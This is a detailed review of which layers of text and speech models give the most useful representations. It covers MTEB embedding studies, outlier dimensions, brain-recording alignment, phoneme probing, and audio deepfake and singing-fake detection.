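Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences in *Layer by Layer*, the paper that made the middle-layer advantage widely known. They used each layer's output as an embedding and tested several model designs. Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that predict the next token. Mamba also predicts the next token, but it carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. BERT sees the whole text at once. LLM2Vec is a version of Llama 3 that its makers converted into a text encoder by letting each token attend in both directions and then training the network further.

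The 32 tasks came from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests for text vectors. Ten are classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic. Nine compare the similarity of two sentences' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. Six involve clustering documents, four involve reranking search results, and three involve deciding whether two texts mean the same thing.

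In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one. Skean and colleagues put the average improvement at between 2 and 16 per cent, with the best layer often around mid-depth. The 16 per cent is the top of the range, and much of the later discussion quotes it without saying so. An earlier paper, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), *Does Representation Matter?*, gives figures for three models on 32 MTEB tasks:

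| Model | Last layer (%) | Best layer (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 46.9 | 50.9 | 4.0 |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8 | 53.3 | 3.5 |
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7 | 66.8 | 2.1 |

The weakest model gains most from using its best layer instead of its last, and the strongest, LLM2Vec, gains least. LLM2Vec is also the only one of the three trained to produce embeddings, so the table doesn't show whether its small gain comes from its strength or its training. All three gains are slightly overstated because the best layer was chosen using the same test scores that measure the gain.

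The main plot in the 2025 paper averages all 32 tasks, so it does not show whether classification gains more from middle layers than clustering does. In BERT, geometric measurements such as how far the token vectors spread out change little with depth, while in Pythia they dip sharply in the middle. Summaries often describe BERT's curve as flat, but that applies to these measurements, not to task scores. Although the two are correlated, an earlier BERT layer could still score higher than the last.

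### Newer models and smaller gains

The advantage of middle layers is smaller for newer models tested with plain linear classification. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on 24 MTEB classification tasks in 31 languages. At each depth, they averaged the token vectors, excluding special tokens, and fitted a logistic regression. The table shows how many points the residual stream at 60 per cent depth gained over the stream after the last block.

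| Family and sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | −1.1 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |

The average gain is half a point. Even with each model's best layer, chosen by test score, the stream gains only about one point.

Model size doesn't explain the difference from Skean and colleagues' results. Within the Llama and Gemma families the gain grows with size, yet these nine models are all larger than the Pythia and Mamba models that gained 3.5 and 4 points. Luck in picking the layer can't explain it either. It might add half a point in a typical sweep, and Odonnat and colleagues' best-layer figure includes the same effect.

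The type of task is a better candidate. Odonnat and colleagues train a classifier for every task. MTEB trains one only for classification tasks, which make up ten of the 32 tasks Skean and colleagues use. The other 22 compare the embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), so there is no trained classifier that could learn to ignore a useless component.

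For example, suppose each text is represented by three numbers: a large component unrelated to meaning, followed by two that encode the topic. Texts A and B share a topic and have the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (30, 1, 0), while text C has a different topic and the vector (100, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.9997 between A and B and 0.9999 between A and C, so a similarity test wrongly pairs A with C. A linear classifier that learns to use only the second and third numbers classifies all three texts correctly. If last layers contain more of these large components than middle layers do, similarity tests will show a bigger middle-layer advantage than trained classifiers will.

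Even with trained classifiers, accuracy on some single properties peaks well before the last layer. In *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a classifier using layer 12 of the 32-block Llama 3 8B tells true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. The best layer may also depend on task difficulty. Work on "concept depth", reviewed in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, found that shallow layers handle simple tasks, while complex abstractions need deeper ones. An average over 24 or 32 tasks combines profiles that peak at different layers, so it can look flatter than any of them.

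### A dip where others find a peak

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the claim about mid-depth outright. It also reports MTEB scores for every layer, using Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. For classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose from the early to the middle layers, fell at around 40 to 60 per cent of depth, and recovered near the top. Clustering improved with depth, though noisily, and reranking hardly changed. Scores usually peaked in the last few layers, but not reliably in the final one.

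They also tested the middle layers with triplets of sentences. Each triplet has an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer succeeds if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate dipped in the middle of the network and rose only in the later layers. A linear probe for the identity of the input word also did worst in the middle layers. So in these models the middle layers had lost the exact wording but did not yet organise the text by meaning.

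All three groups agree that the last layer is often not the best, but they disagree about whether the best layer is halfway up or near the end, even though their models overlap. Odonnat and colleagues found that the layer at 60 per cent depth was slightly better than the last layer for the 3B Llama and all three Gemma 3 models, while Rizwan and colleagues found a trough in performance at about that depth in the same families.

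The number of languages tested may explain part of this difference. Odonnat and colleagues' tasks cover 31 languages, and there is some evidence that the first and last layers handle features particular to one language while the middle layers represent content that languages share. A benchmark with many languages would then favour the middle layers. Running the same models through both sets of tasks with one pooling method would settle this with fairly little effort, but nobody has done it.

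### Normalisation, pooling and outlier dimensions

Some of the last layer's weakness may come from the way people read it. Four suspects have some evidence for or against them.

Normalisation affects the size of the middle layers' advantage over the last layer but does not create it. A language model normalises its last residual stream before it predicts a token, whereas Odonnat and colleagues' baseline reads the stream before that step. They also read a normalised copy of the stream inside each block, and it scored higher than the raw stream at every depth, so an unnormalised last layer is a weak baseline. When they compared normalised copies with one another, the middle still beat the end in all nine models.

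The shape of the layer profile depends on how token vectors are pooled. In Rizwan and colleagues' triplet test, averaging tokens generally did better than using the last token alone, and the mid-depth dip appeared mostly with averaging. Last-token results stayed level or improved slowly over the same layers, so a profile made with one pooling method is a poor guide to the other. A plausible but untested explanation for the weaker last-token results is that a next-token model uses the last token's vector to predict what comes next, which makes it a poor summary of the sentence.

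Outlier dimensions are components whose values are far larger than the rest, like the 100 in the example above. According to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), they are more common in the last layer than in earlier ones, and in many models they push the prediction towards frequent words as a default guess. In Pythia 12B, most components that are outliers in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers. A push towards predicting "the" carries no information about a document's topic, and it could easily distort cosine similarities between last-layer vectors. Skean and colleagues also found a clear gain from middle layers in the Pythia family.

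In some other models, the outliers are in the wrong layers to explain the middle-layer advantage. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured the largest values in each layer, which reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. In the middle layers of that model and GPT-2, one or two directions held 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, so outliers should lower those layers' scores in a similarity test. Llama 3 8B had no such extremes. Its largest values grew gradually to 30 or 40, and its variance was spread over hundreds of directions at every depth. Yet it had the largest middle-layer gain of Odonnat and colleagues' nine models, though only 1.3 points. Outliers probably explain some of the advantage in some models, but the advantage also exists without them.

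The choice of probe can make the last layers look worse than they are. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), ridge regression on the later layers of Llama models scored below random guessing, while a non-linear support vector machine with a radial kernel still worked. The paper interprets this as a sign that the later layers encode the labels non-linearly. That agrees with *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which finds that experiments report the clearest linear structure at intermediate layers and non-linear structure most often at the last. But a probe that has learned nothing should score at chance, so scores below chance suggest that the fit itself went wrong, perhaps because a few huge components dominated it. The distinction matters little to someone who will use a linear classifier, since the features are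 hard to use either way, but it matters a lot for claims about what information the last layer has lost.

### Models trained to output embeddings

A language model learns to predict tokens, and its last layer serves that purpose. An embedding model is trained further to place texts with similar meanings close together. The loss applies to the network's final output vector, so the last layer ought to become more useful than the middle layers.

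Rizwan and colleagues tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding 8B and KaLM, which is built on Gemma 3 12B. The last layer was usually the best or close to it, so a slightly earlier layer may sometimes be a better choice. Scores stayed level or rose slightly through the middle layers, then rose sharply towards the end. Unlike the general-purpose models, these two showed little sign of a second peak in the middle layers.

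LLM2Vec kept more of the old pattern. In Skean and colleagues' 2024 paper, an earlier layer beat its last layer on every task, with an average gain of 2.1 points. The tested version had gone through two rounds of training without labelled pairs. Such training may change the top layers less than supervised training does, but comparing one such model with two others is not enough to show this.

Embedding models can score well in their upper layers and still rely on wording. Rizwan and colleagues found the models almost perfect on triplets that differ in a named entity. The models often failed, even in the upper layers, on a harder set that changes a colour, a size or who does what to whom and keeps the rest of the sentence the same. A search system that has to tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog" could not safely use any single layer of these models.

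### Agreement with brain recordings

Middle layers also tend to match recordings of the human brain better than last layers do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. In most of them, people in the scanner read or listened to a text and the experimenters fed the same text to a model. The experimenters then ran a layer sweep with brain activity in place of labels, fitting a linear map from each layer's vectors to the activity at each point in the brain. They often included several time lags because blood flow responds seconds late. A layer's brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on text the map had not seen.

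Toneva and Wehbe reported in 2019 that middle layers best matched activity in the brain's language areas, and many later studies found the same. Oota and colleagues found the strongest match in the middle layers of BERT and GPT-2. Aw and Toneva found improvements in four encoder-decoder models at intermediate depths or spread over many layers, but never a peak at the last layer. The exact depth varies between models. When Antonello and colleagues compared two families of next-token models on brain recordings of people listening to podcasts, LLaMA peaked fairly early and then declined slowly, while OPT peaked about three-quarters of the way up. They suggest that LLaMA's larger training set made the difference. "Middle" can therefore mean anything from about a quarter to three-quarters of the depth. Because the studies differ in stimuli, brain regions and scoring, López-Cardona and colleagues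 advise reading the results as qualitative patterns.

A high brain score may also reflect the shape of the vectors more than their content. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that much of the apparent advantage of larger models came from their longer vectors, which give a linear map more numbers to fit with. Vector length can't explain an advantage of middle layers, because it is the same in every layer of a network. But the number of directions a layer uses does change with depth. Antonello and Cheng found that the layers using the most directions, mostly middle layers, aligned best with the brain. A linear map from these layers may predict brain activity better simply because they have more independent features.

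Content does seem to play some part. When Merlin and Toneva removed the contribution of individual words and of next-word prediction, some of the match with the brain's language areas remained. Oota and colleagues found that specific linguistic properties contributed to this match. Neither result shows how much of the middle layers' lead over the last layer would remain if every layer had the same number of usable directions.

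## Audio models: sound, speech sounds, words and speakers by layer

The order of information by layer is more consistent in speech encoders than in BERT, where it is only a loose tendency. Acoustic information is easiest to decode from layers near the input, and words from later layers. In some encoders, the last layers become more like the input again. These depths vary with the training target, the training data and the task, and for some tasks researchers still disagree about which half of the network to use.

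### From sound to words in wav2vec 2.0

Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, released in 2020, learns from recordings without transcripts. It has the same layout as HuBERT, with convolutional layers below a stack of transformer blocks. Training hides parts of each recording, and the network learns to pick the true content of each hidden part from among distractors.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, examined two versions of a speech model, one with 12 blocks trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and one with 24 blocks trained on 60,000 hours. They analyzed the layers without training probes. For sound, they used CCA to compare each layer with 80 standard measurements of energy in different frequency bands. For meaning, they compared the vector of each spoken word with the word's GloVe vector, which comes from text alone. For speech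 sounds and word identity, they sorted a layer's vectors into clusters (500 for sounds, 5,000 for words) and calculated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and its label. The table gives the layers where each measure was highest.

| Information | 12-block model | 24-block model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy by frequency band | last convolutional layers, first blocks | last convolutional layers to layer 2 |
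| Speech sounds | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | close to speech sounds | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

Information about word meaning peaks at a relative depth of 0.58 to 0.67 in both models. The sequence from speech sounds to words to meaning appears mostly in the larger model, since all three peak within about two layers of one another in the smaller one. In the larger model, information about speech sounds dips at layers 13 to 17, which hold the most information about words. A 24-block model trained on only 960 hours of audio has no such dip, so Pasad and colleagues attribute it to the larger training set and not to the size of the network.

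These measurements can rise with depth because, as in text, attention brings information into each vector from the rest of the input. A fall may mean that the information has become harder to extract, or that attention has spread it to neighbouring frames.

The vectors become less similar to the input (the output of the convolutional layers) up to about the middle of the network, then more similar again, although the last two layers often break this pattern. Pasad and colleagues attribute the rise to the training task, which rewards the network for recognising the true hidden segment among distractors and so for ending with vectors that resemble that segment. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech supports this explanation, because the return towards the input then disappears from the last few layers, which also become better at identifying words.

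### Training targets and the upper layers

A year later, *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) applied the method to 11 speech models that differ in what they learn to predict. wav2vec 2.0 and XLSR-53, a version trained on 53 languages, recover the output of their own convolutional layers. HuBERT predicts clusters from a middle layer of an earlier model. Microsoft's WavLM predicts the same clusters as HuBERT, but from speech with added noise or overlapping talkers. AV-HuBERT also predicts clusters and learns from video of the speakers' lips.

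The return towards the input was strongest in models trained to recover convolutional features. In these models, information about speech sounds and words peaked in the middle layers and dropped in the highest ones. HuBERT, WavLM and AV-HuBERT kept more of this information in their upper layers. An untrained network changed little from layer to layer, so the patterns come from pretraining, not the network's design. FaST-VGS also shows the return, although it learns only to match speech with images. Pasad and colleagues have no explanation for this, but FaST-VGS starts from wav2vec 2.0's weights, so it may have inherited the pattern.

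They also tested single layers on transcription and on identifying what a speaker wants, and compared them with a learned weighted sum of all layers, like the one Tenney and colleagues used on BERT. For transcription, the best single layer beat the weighted sum by a relative 4 to 9 per cent in the small wav2vec 2.0 and both sizes of HuBERT. On the tasks that depend on meaning, the best layer matched or beat the sum, except for HuBERT on one task. The best layer was never one of the top two.

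In the same study, a layer's learned weight had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with its task score across ten pairs of task and model, while CCA with word labels reached 0.90. Learned weights are therefore weak evidence of which layers are useful. A good CCA score does not guarantee that a layer is useful either. Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 had a CCA score of 0.6 for speech sounds, but transcription models built on them failed to train.

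### The best phoneme layer during training

HuBERT allows a cleaner test of the target's effect because it is trained in two stages with the same network design and objective. Stage 1 predicts clusters made from a standard spectral description of the sound. Stage 2 starts again from random weights and predicts clusters made from layer 6 of the stage 1 model. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) pretrained HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base from scratch, saved copies throughout training, and fitted probes to all 12 layers of each copy.

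One probe classified phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, like the first sounds of "bat" and "pat". In stage 1, the best layer for this was layer 1 after 100 updates and layer 5 at the end, after 250,000. In stage 2, which trained a separate network, it was layer 9 both after 250,000 updates and at the end, after 400,000. The two networks have the same design and objective, and at 250,000 updates they had trained for equally long, so the move from layer 5 to layer 9 follows the change of target. The earlier move from layer 1 to layer 5 happened within one network as it trained. A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer peaked at the same layers.

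In wav2vec 2.0, the best phoneme layer settled at 7 or 8 within about 20,000 training updates. Three 12-block networks with the same general layout therefore have their best phoneme layer at 5, 7 or 8, and 9, so depth alone would be a poor guide to where phoneme information is.

Scores for other properties of speech peak at other layers, and some barely change with depth. The table gives the best layer and its score at the end of training. The score is R² for absolute pitch and F1 for the rest, where F1 balances misses against false alarms and a perfect score is 1. The two models were trained under different settings, so their scores are less comparable than their best layers.

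| Property | HuBERT Base | wav2vec 2.0 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch | layer 1, 0.89 | layer 1, 0.92 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's own range | layer 7, 0.85 | layer 5, 0.86 |
| Boundaries between phonemes | layer 4, 0.76 | layer 1, 0.79 |
| Which syllable has the stress | layer 7, 0.87 | layer 8, 0.88 |
| Phoneme identity | layer 9, 0.76 | layer 8, 0.83 |

Absolute pitch falls to an R² of about 0.69 at layer 8 of HuBERT. Relative pitch is nearly flat, at about 0.80 to 0.86 in every layer. Stress is flat too, except in wav2vec 2.0's top two layers, where it falls to 0.64. Tanibata and colleagues tested the prediction that melody and rhythm come earlier than phonemes, as they seem to in infants, and it failed. Properties that a probe can read directly from the sound, whether pitch or phoneme boundaries, appear early in training and in low layers. Phoneme identity depends on context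 and develops later, in higher layers. Stage 2 has only two saved copies, so the study can't show when in that stage the peak reached layer 9.

### Encoders trained to transcribe

Whisper's encoder learns from transcripts and must pass everything the decoder needs through its last layer, so that layer should resemble the input less than wav2vec 2.0's does. The fine-tuned copies of wav2vec 2.0 fit this reasoning, but Whisper's best layer still depends on the task. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reviews two studies in which the best layers came before the last. Yue and colleagues detected dysarthria, a disorder of speech movement, best from layers 13 to 15 of Whisper Medium, whose encoder has 24 blocks. Batra and colleagues detected stuttering best from middle to late layers.

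Mojarad and Tang compared Whisper Small with wav2vec 2.0 Base, which have the same number of blocks and the same vector length. They studied a regular feature of African American English in which speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". Their 6,760 examples come from conversations recorded in Washington and Detroit, and no speaker appears in both training and test data. Probes on both encoders distinguished the reduced forms from the full ones with high accuracy. In both encoders, the vectors for reduced forms also held traces of the missing consonant.

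In another reviewed study, Gessinger and colleagues put gaps or noise into words and tested how well a probe could recover the features of the missing sound. The probe did better with wav2vec 2.0 than with Whisper, especially for real words. This is what one would expect from the models' training objectives, since wav2vec 2.0 learns to fill in hidden stretches of sound, which is close to what the test measures.

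### Speakers, emotion and depression

Speaker identity matters least for transcription, and the evidence on which layers encode it is indirect. Summaries of the earlier literature disagree. Tanibata and colleagues describe speaker cues as a feature of low layers, while *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (Mallat, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies as finding speaker information in late ones. Absolute pitch, one cue to who is speaking, peaks at layer 1, but speakers also differ in accent and pronunciation habits, which may peak at other depths.

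Speaker identity is easy to read from the middle of WavLM, whichever layer is best for it. Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, measured how much it inflates scores when experimenters don't split the data by speaker. They fitted a logistic regression to layer 6 of WavLM Base-Plus, a 12-block model, to detect depression in Mandarin speech. F1 was 0.628 when each speaker appeared in only the training or the test data, but 0.856 when they split the three-second clips at random, so that the same people appeared in both. In English, this leak raised F1 from 0.481 to 0.747. A layer sweep with the same leak could easily rank layers by how well they identify speakers rather than how well they predict the intended label.

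Pattanayak and colleagues tested layers 6 to 9 of WavLM Base-Plus and layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 of the 24-block WavLM Large. When trained on both languages and tested on Mandarin, their method did best at layer 8 of the smaller model, with an F1 of 0.561. The test set had only ten speakers, five of them depressed, so one depressed speaker changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points. They chose the layers in advance, based on earlier work that favoured the middle, so we can't tell from this experiment whether middle layers beat the first or last ones. Neighbouring layers differed little. The larger model did better in English but clearly worse in Mandarin, where the 95 per cent interval for F1 was 0.184 to 0.236 at its layer 12, against 0.462 to 0.513 at layer 6 of the smaller model. Both layers are about halfway through their models, so matching layers by relative depth didn't make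 their features equally useful in another language.

For emotion, part of the evidence for middle layers comes from earlier studies cited by Pattanayak and colleagues. Han and colleagues found that intermediate layers worked best for recognising emotion across languages, and Maji and colleagues found the same for depression with HuBERT. The probes for pitch make this plausible, because emotion changes how high someone speaks compared with their usual voice, and relative pitch peaks at layers 5 to 7, while absolute pitch peaks at the bottom. However, the results for relative pitch vary so little across layers that they give no strong reason to prefer one middle layer to another. Li's doctoral thesis, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2025), reports that speech models that are good at transcription often fail to capture the tone-of-voice cues that emotion recognition needs.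 The choice of layer may therefore matter less than the choice of encoder.

### Fake speech

The largest set of layer comparisons in audio comes from research on detecting synthetic or converted voices. Researchers measure these detectors by equal error rate. The detector gives each clip a score, and researchers set the threshold so that the share of fake clips accepted as real equals the share of real clips rejected. That shared value is the equal error rate, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

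Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, worked mainly with XLS-R, a 24-block relative of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. They first trained a separate classifier on each layer, using one set of real and fake clips, and ranked the layers by average accuracy on six test sets. Layer 19 had the highest average, 79.0 per cent, followed by layers 6, 17 and 7. They then kept XLS-R frozen and trained a small neural network on those four layers together, and trained the same network on other combinations of layers for comparison.

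| XLS-R layers | Error on validation data from the training source (%) | Average error on five other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 19 | 0.13 | 4.53 |
| 6, 7, 17, 19 | 0.12 | 4.59 |
| 7–10 | 0.12 | 5.13 |
| 13–16 | 0.18 | 5.89 |
| 1–6 | 0.13 | 6.50 |
| 19 alone | 0.22 | 6.94 |
| 21–24 | 0.30 | 8.74 |
| 1–4 | 0.21 | 12.55 |
| 1, 2, 23, 24 | 0.39 | 25.28 |

The four chosen layers lie on either side of the network's middle, at relative depths of about 0.25 to 0.29 and 0.71 to 0.79. The last four layers have nearly twice the error of the chosen four, and the first four have almost three times as much. Layers 6 and 19 alone do as well as all four chosen layers.

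The 4.59 error is an optimistic estimate for two reasons. First, every figure in the table comes from one random seed, which was the best of three for the chosen layers. Their average over the three seeds was 4.81. Second, Beheshti and colleagues ranked the layers on the same datasets that they used for the final scores. When they repeated the ranking with one dataset left out at a time, layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four every time, layer 17 did so four times out of six, and layer 7 only twice. Layer 11 was 0.2 points behind layer 7 in the original ranking. Swapping, adding or dropping layers near the chosen ones changed the error by no more than the variation between seeds. The evidence for two regions of the network is therefore much stronger than the evidence for these four particular layers.

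Validation error could not have identified the good layers. Every combination has an error below 0.4 per cent on data like the training set, including the one that fails on a quarter of clips from elsewhere.

In other 24-layer encoders, the same procedure picked different layers. It picked layers 7 to 10 in WavLM Large and layers 14, 17, 20 and 21 in XLSR-53. Layer 19, the best in XLS-R, ranked 19th of 24 in WavLM Large. XLS-R and XLSR-53 share a contrastive objective and a 24-block design, so the objective alone can't explain why their useful layers differ. XLS-R was trained on nearly eight times as many hours of speech and more than twice as many languages.

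Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, ran single-layer sweeps on six frozen encoders and found the same broad shape in each. Error starts high, drops sharply in the early-to-middle layers and rises again towards the output. Their best layers were mostly low:

| Encoder | Blocks | Best single layer | Relative depth |
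|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 48 | 9 | 0.19 |
| XLS-R | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| WavLM Base | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| WavLM Large | 24 | 8 | 0.33 |
| BEATs | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |

MMS is a very large multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, and BEATs is Microsoft's encoder for general audio. Serrano and colleagues say they chose these layers by hand after seeing the test results, so the scores are a best case. Averaged over four datasets, a detector using the chosen layer scored higher than one combining all layers for BEATs, MMS and WavLM Large, but lower for the other three models.

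El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (2025) used learned layer weights in *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*. They found that detectors put the most weight on layers 1 to 6 of small encoders and on the lower half of large ones, particularly around layers 4 to 7. Given the 0.66 correlation that Pasad and colleagues found, the weights are only a rough guide, and the preference for low layers doesn't hold in every encoder. Serrano and colleagues found that a detector combining all layers of XLS-R put substantial weight on the high ones. Beheshti and colleagues' network, which also uses XLS-R, had an error of 6.50 per cent with the first six layers and 4.59 per cent with their own selection of layers.

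### Layer 4 or layer 11 of WavLM

WavLM Base has 12 blocks, and most studies of fake speech detection find that its best single layer is between 3 and 6. Mallat and colleagues got their best result from layer 11. They took the mean and standard deviation of each layer's vectors over time and trained a linear classifier on ASVspoof 5, a large collection of real and fake speech from a public challenge. Error on the evaluation set fell with depth to 6.07 per cent at layer 11, then rose to 7.3 per cent at layer 12. Layer 11 also had the lowest error on the development set, so it could be chosen without using the evaluation data. Using all 13 states together gave an error of 8.08 per cent.

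The obvious differences between the studies don't explain the gap. Serrano and colleagues also trained on ASVspoof 5, and their single-layer classifier was simple, but they chose layer 4. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, used the same means and standard deviations as Mallat and colleagues and got the lowest error at layer 5, or at layer 4 on recordings from the internet. They trained a small neural network as the classifier on an older collection, ASVspoof 2019. Differences in the test data may matter more. Serrano and colleagues picked layer 4 for its results across several unfamiliar datasets. Its error on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set was 9.5 per cent, worse than that of Mallat and colleagues' layer 11, so late layers may suit that collection in particular. But Serrano and colleagues report that error rose in layers closer to the output on every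 dataset they used, so the dispute remains open.

The evidence for Mallat and colleagues' explanation of why layer 11 works is conflicting. They argue that late layers are more sensitive to voice quality, such as small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds, which speech synthesisers distort. In their CCA, the correlation for the harmonics-to-noise ratio, a measure of voice quality, rose from 0.55 at the input to the first block to 0.94 at layer 12. Elabid and Arar probed the same model for the same property with ridge regression and found the opposite trend, with R² falling from 0.91 at layer 1 to 0.72 at layer 12. The methods are a likely source of the conflict. Mallat and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 50 directions with the most variance, while Elabid and Arar gave the regression all 768 components. A property that accounts for little of the variance in the early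 layers would be lost in the reduction but still be easy for a regression to find. In Elabid and Arar's tests, the layers that best detected fakes were also not the ones where acoustic properties were easiest to read.

The best layer also varies by attack. Mallat and colleagues found that one synthesiser in the development data, which joins recorded fragments of speech, was almost undetectable in early layers but easy to detect in late ones, with error falling from as much as 80 per cent to about 5 per cent. For three newer systems, error exceeded 30 per cent in late layers and was lower in the middle ones. A dataset's mix of attacks could therefore be enough to change which layer performs best.

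### Whether the rankings survive trimmed silence

Elabid and Arar tested whether the favoured layers detect fake speech or something that happens to accompany it. In the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data, real recordings begin with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence and fake ones with 0.05 seconds. A classifier given only measurements of silence had an error of 18.8 per cent. They trimmed the silence from the start and end of every clip and repeated the whole sweep, training and testing on the trimmed audio.

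| WavLM Base layer | Error with silence (%) | Error after trimming (%) | Change of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.15 | 15.97 | 6th to 12th |
| 2 | 2.78 | 11.90 | 5th to 10th |
| 3 | 1.61 | 8.67 | 3rd to 5th |
| 4 | 1.48 | 5.99 | 2nd to 3rd |
| 5 | 1.37 | 5.03 | 1st to 1st |
| 6 | 2.37 | 5.26 | 4th to 2nd |
| 7–12 | 3.23–5.89 | 6.72–11.94 | same relative order |

Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.58. This measure is the number of layer pairs that stay in the same order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve layers make 66 pairs, so about 52 kept their order and 14 swapped. Most of the change came from layers 1 and 2, which had scored fairly well only because of the silence. On the recordings from the internet, where real clips don't start with more silence than fake ones, τ was 0.73 to 0.76.

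Layer 5 remained the best under the mildest trimming of silence, but stricter trimming, which risks cutting off quiet speech as well, moved the best layer to 6. So the silence doesn't explain the advantage of layers 3 to 6, and removing it doesn't make layer 11 competitive. The silence does make comparisons among the earliest layers less reliable on this dataset. A probe could predict the length of the opening silence equally well from every layer (an R² of about 0.74), yet trimming only the test audio hurt some layers three times as much as others, so the classifiers did not all depend on that information to the same degree.

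Many pipelines pad clips with zeros to make them equally long. In WavLM Base, the first convolutional layer normalises over the whole clip, including the zeros, so padding changes the vectors of the real speech. On clean audio, padding changed the layer 4 features by an average of 31 per cent of their size. A standard option that makes the transformer ignore the padding only halved this change.

### Singing, noise and echo

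Middle layers also worked best for detecting fake singing. Hurt and Yang (2026), in *Which Layer to Trust?*, trained a detector on each layer of XLS-R and of XEUS, a 19-block encoder pretrained on more than a million hours of speech in 4,057 languages. They tested the detectors on clips from singing synthesisers that were not in the detectors' training data. In XEUS, layer 10 was best, with an error of 7.50 per cent, and the last layer was 2 percentage points worse. In XLS-R, layer 9 was best, at 5.71 per cent, and the last layer was more than 4 points worse. A learned mix of all layers did not beat the best single layer in either model.

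The fakes in the main test came from only 11 singers. When Hurt and Yang resampled the singers to test how much the results depended on them, XEUS's 2-point gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, but XLS-R's gap still was. They also chose a layer using the development set, as a practitioner would have to, though it contains the same synthesisers as the training data. This choice added 2.3 points of error in XEUS and 4.1 in XLS-R. As in Beheshti and colleagues' table, errors on fakes from familiar synthesisers were too small and too similar to separate the layers. Between layers 3 and 12 of XEUS, the development error ranged only from 1.23 to 1.65 per cent, while the test error ranged from 7.5 to 15.1.

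Damaged audio changed how error varied across layers. Moderate background noise doubled XEUS's error at layer 10 and widened the last layer's disadvantage from 2 points to 7. Adding room echo removed that disadvantage, and layers 10 to 19 became about equally good. In XLS-R, echo moved the best layer down to 6 or 7 and made the upper layers worse. This difference may come from pretraining, in which XEUS learned to remove echo and XLS-R did not, but the two encoders also differ in design, size and data, and Hurt and Yang don't attribute the effect to any one of these.

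### Animal and environmental sound

Encoders for general sound are often used on recordings unlike their training data, and animal sound is an extreme case. *Multi-Layer Attentive Probing Improves Transfer of Audio Representations for Bioacoustics* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares probes on the last layer with probes on a learned weighted sum of all layers. It tests BEATs, a similar encoder called EAT, the bird-sound encoder BirdAVES, and several versions further trained on labelled animal sounds. One of its two benchmarks, BEANS, includes tasks such as identifying individual bats, dog breeds and mosquito species. The other, BirdSet, consists of identifying bird species in noisy outdoor recordings.

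Using all layers was better than using only the last layer for every encoder. The gain was around 0.08 in accuracy or average precision on BEANS and 0.03 on BirdSet. It was largest for BirdAVES, a HuBERT-style model trained only on birds, and smaller for EAT. Using only the last layer hurt less on birds, which dominate the training data of several of these models, than on other animals. This fits the idea that a network's top layers specialise in its training data, but it could also reflect differences in difficulty between the benchmarks.

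Part of the gain from using all layers instead of only the last might come from a bigger probe. With linear classifiers, the all-layer version had 11 to 33 times as many trainable weights as the last-layer version. With attentive probes, both versions had about 2.4 million, and the all-layer version still did better. The comparison doesn't show which layer helped, but Miron and colleagues report that no single layer was best across the datasets.

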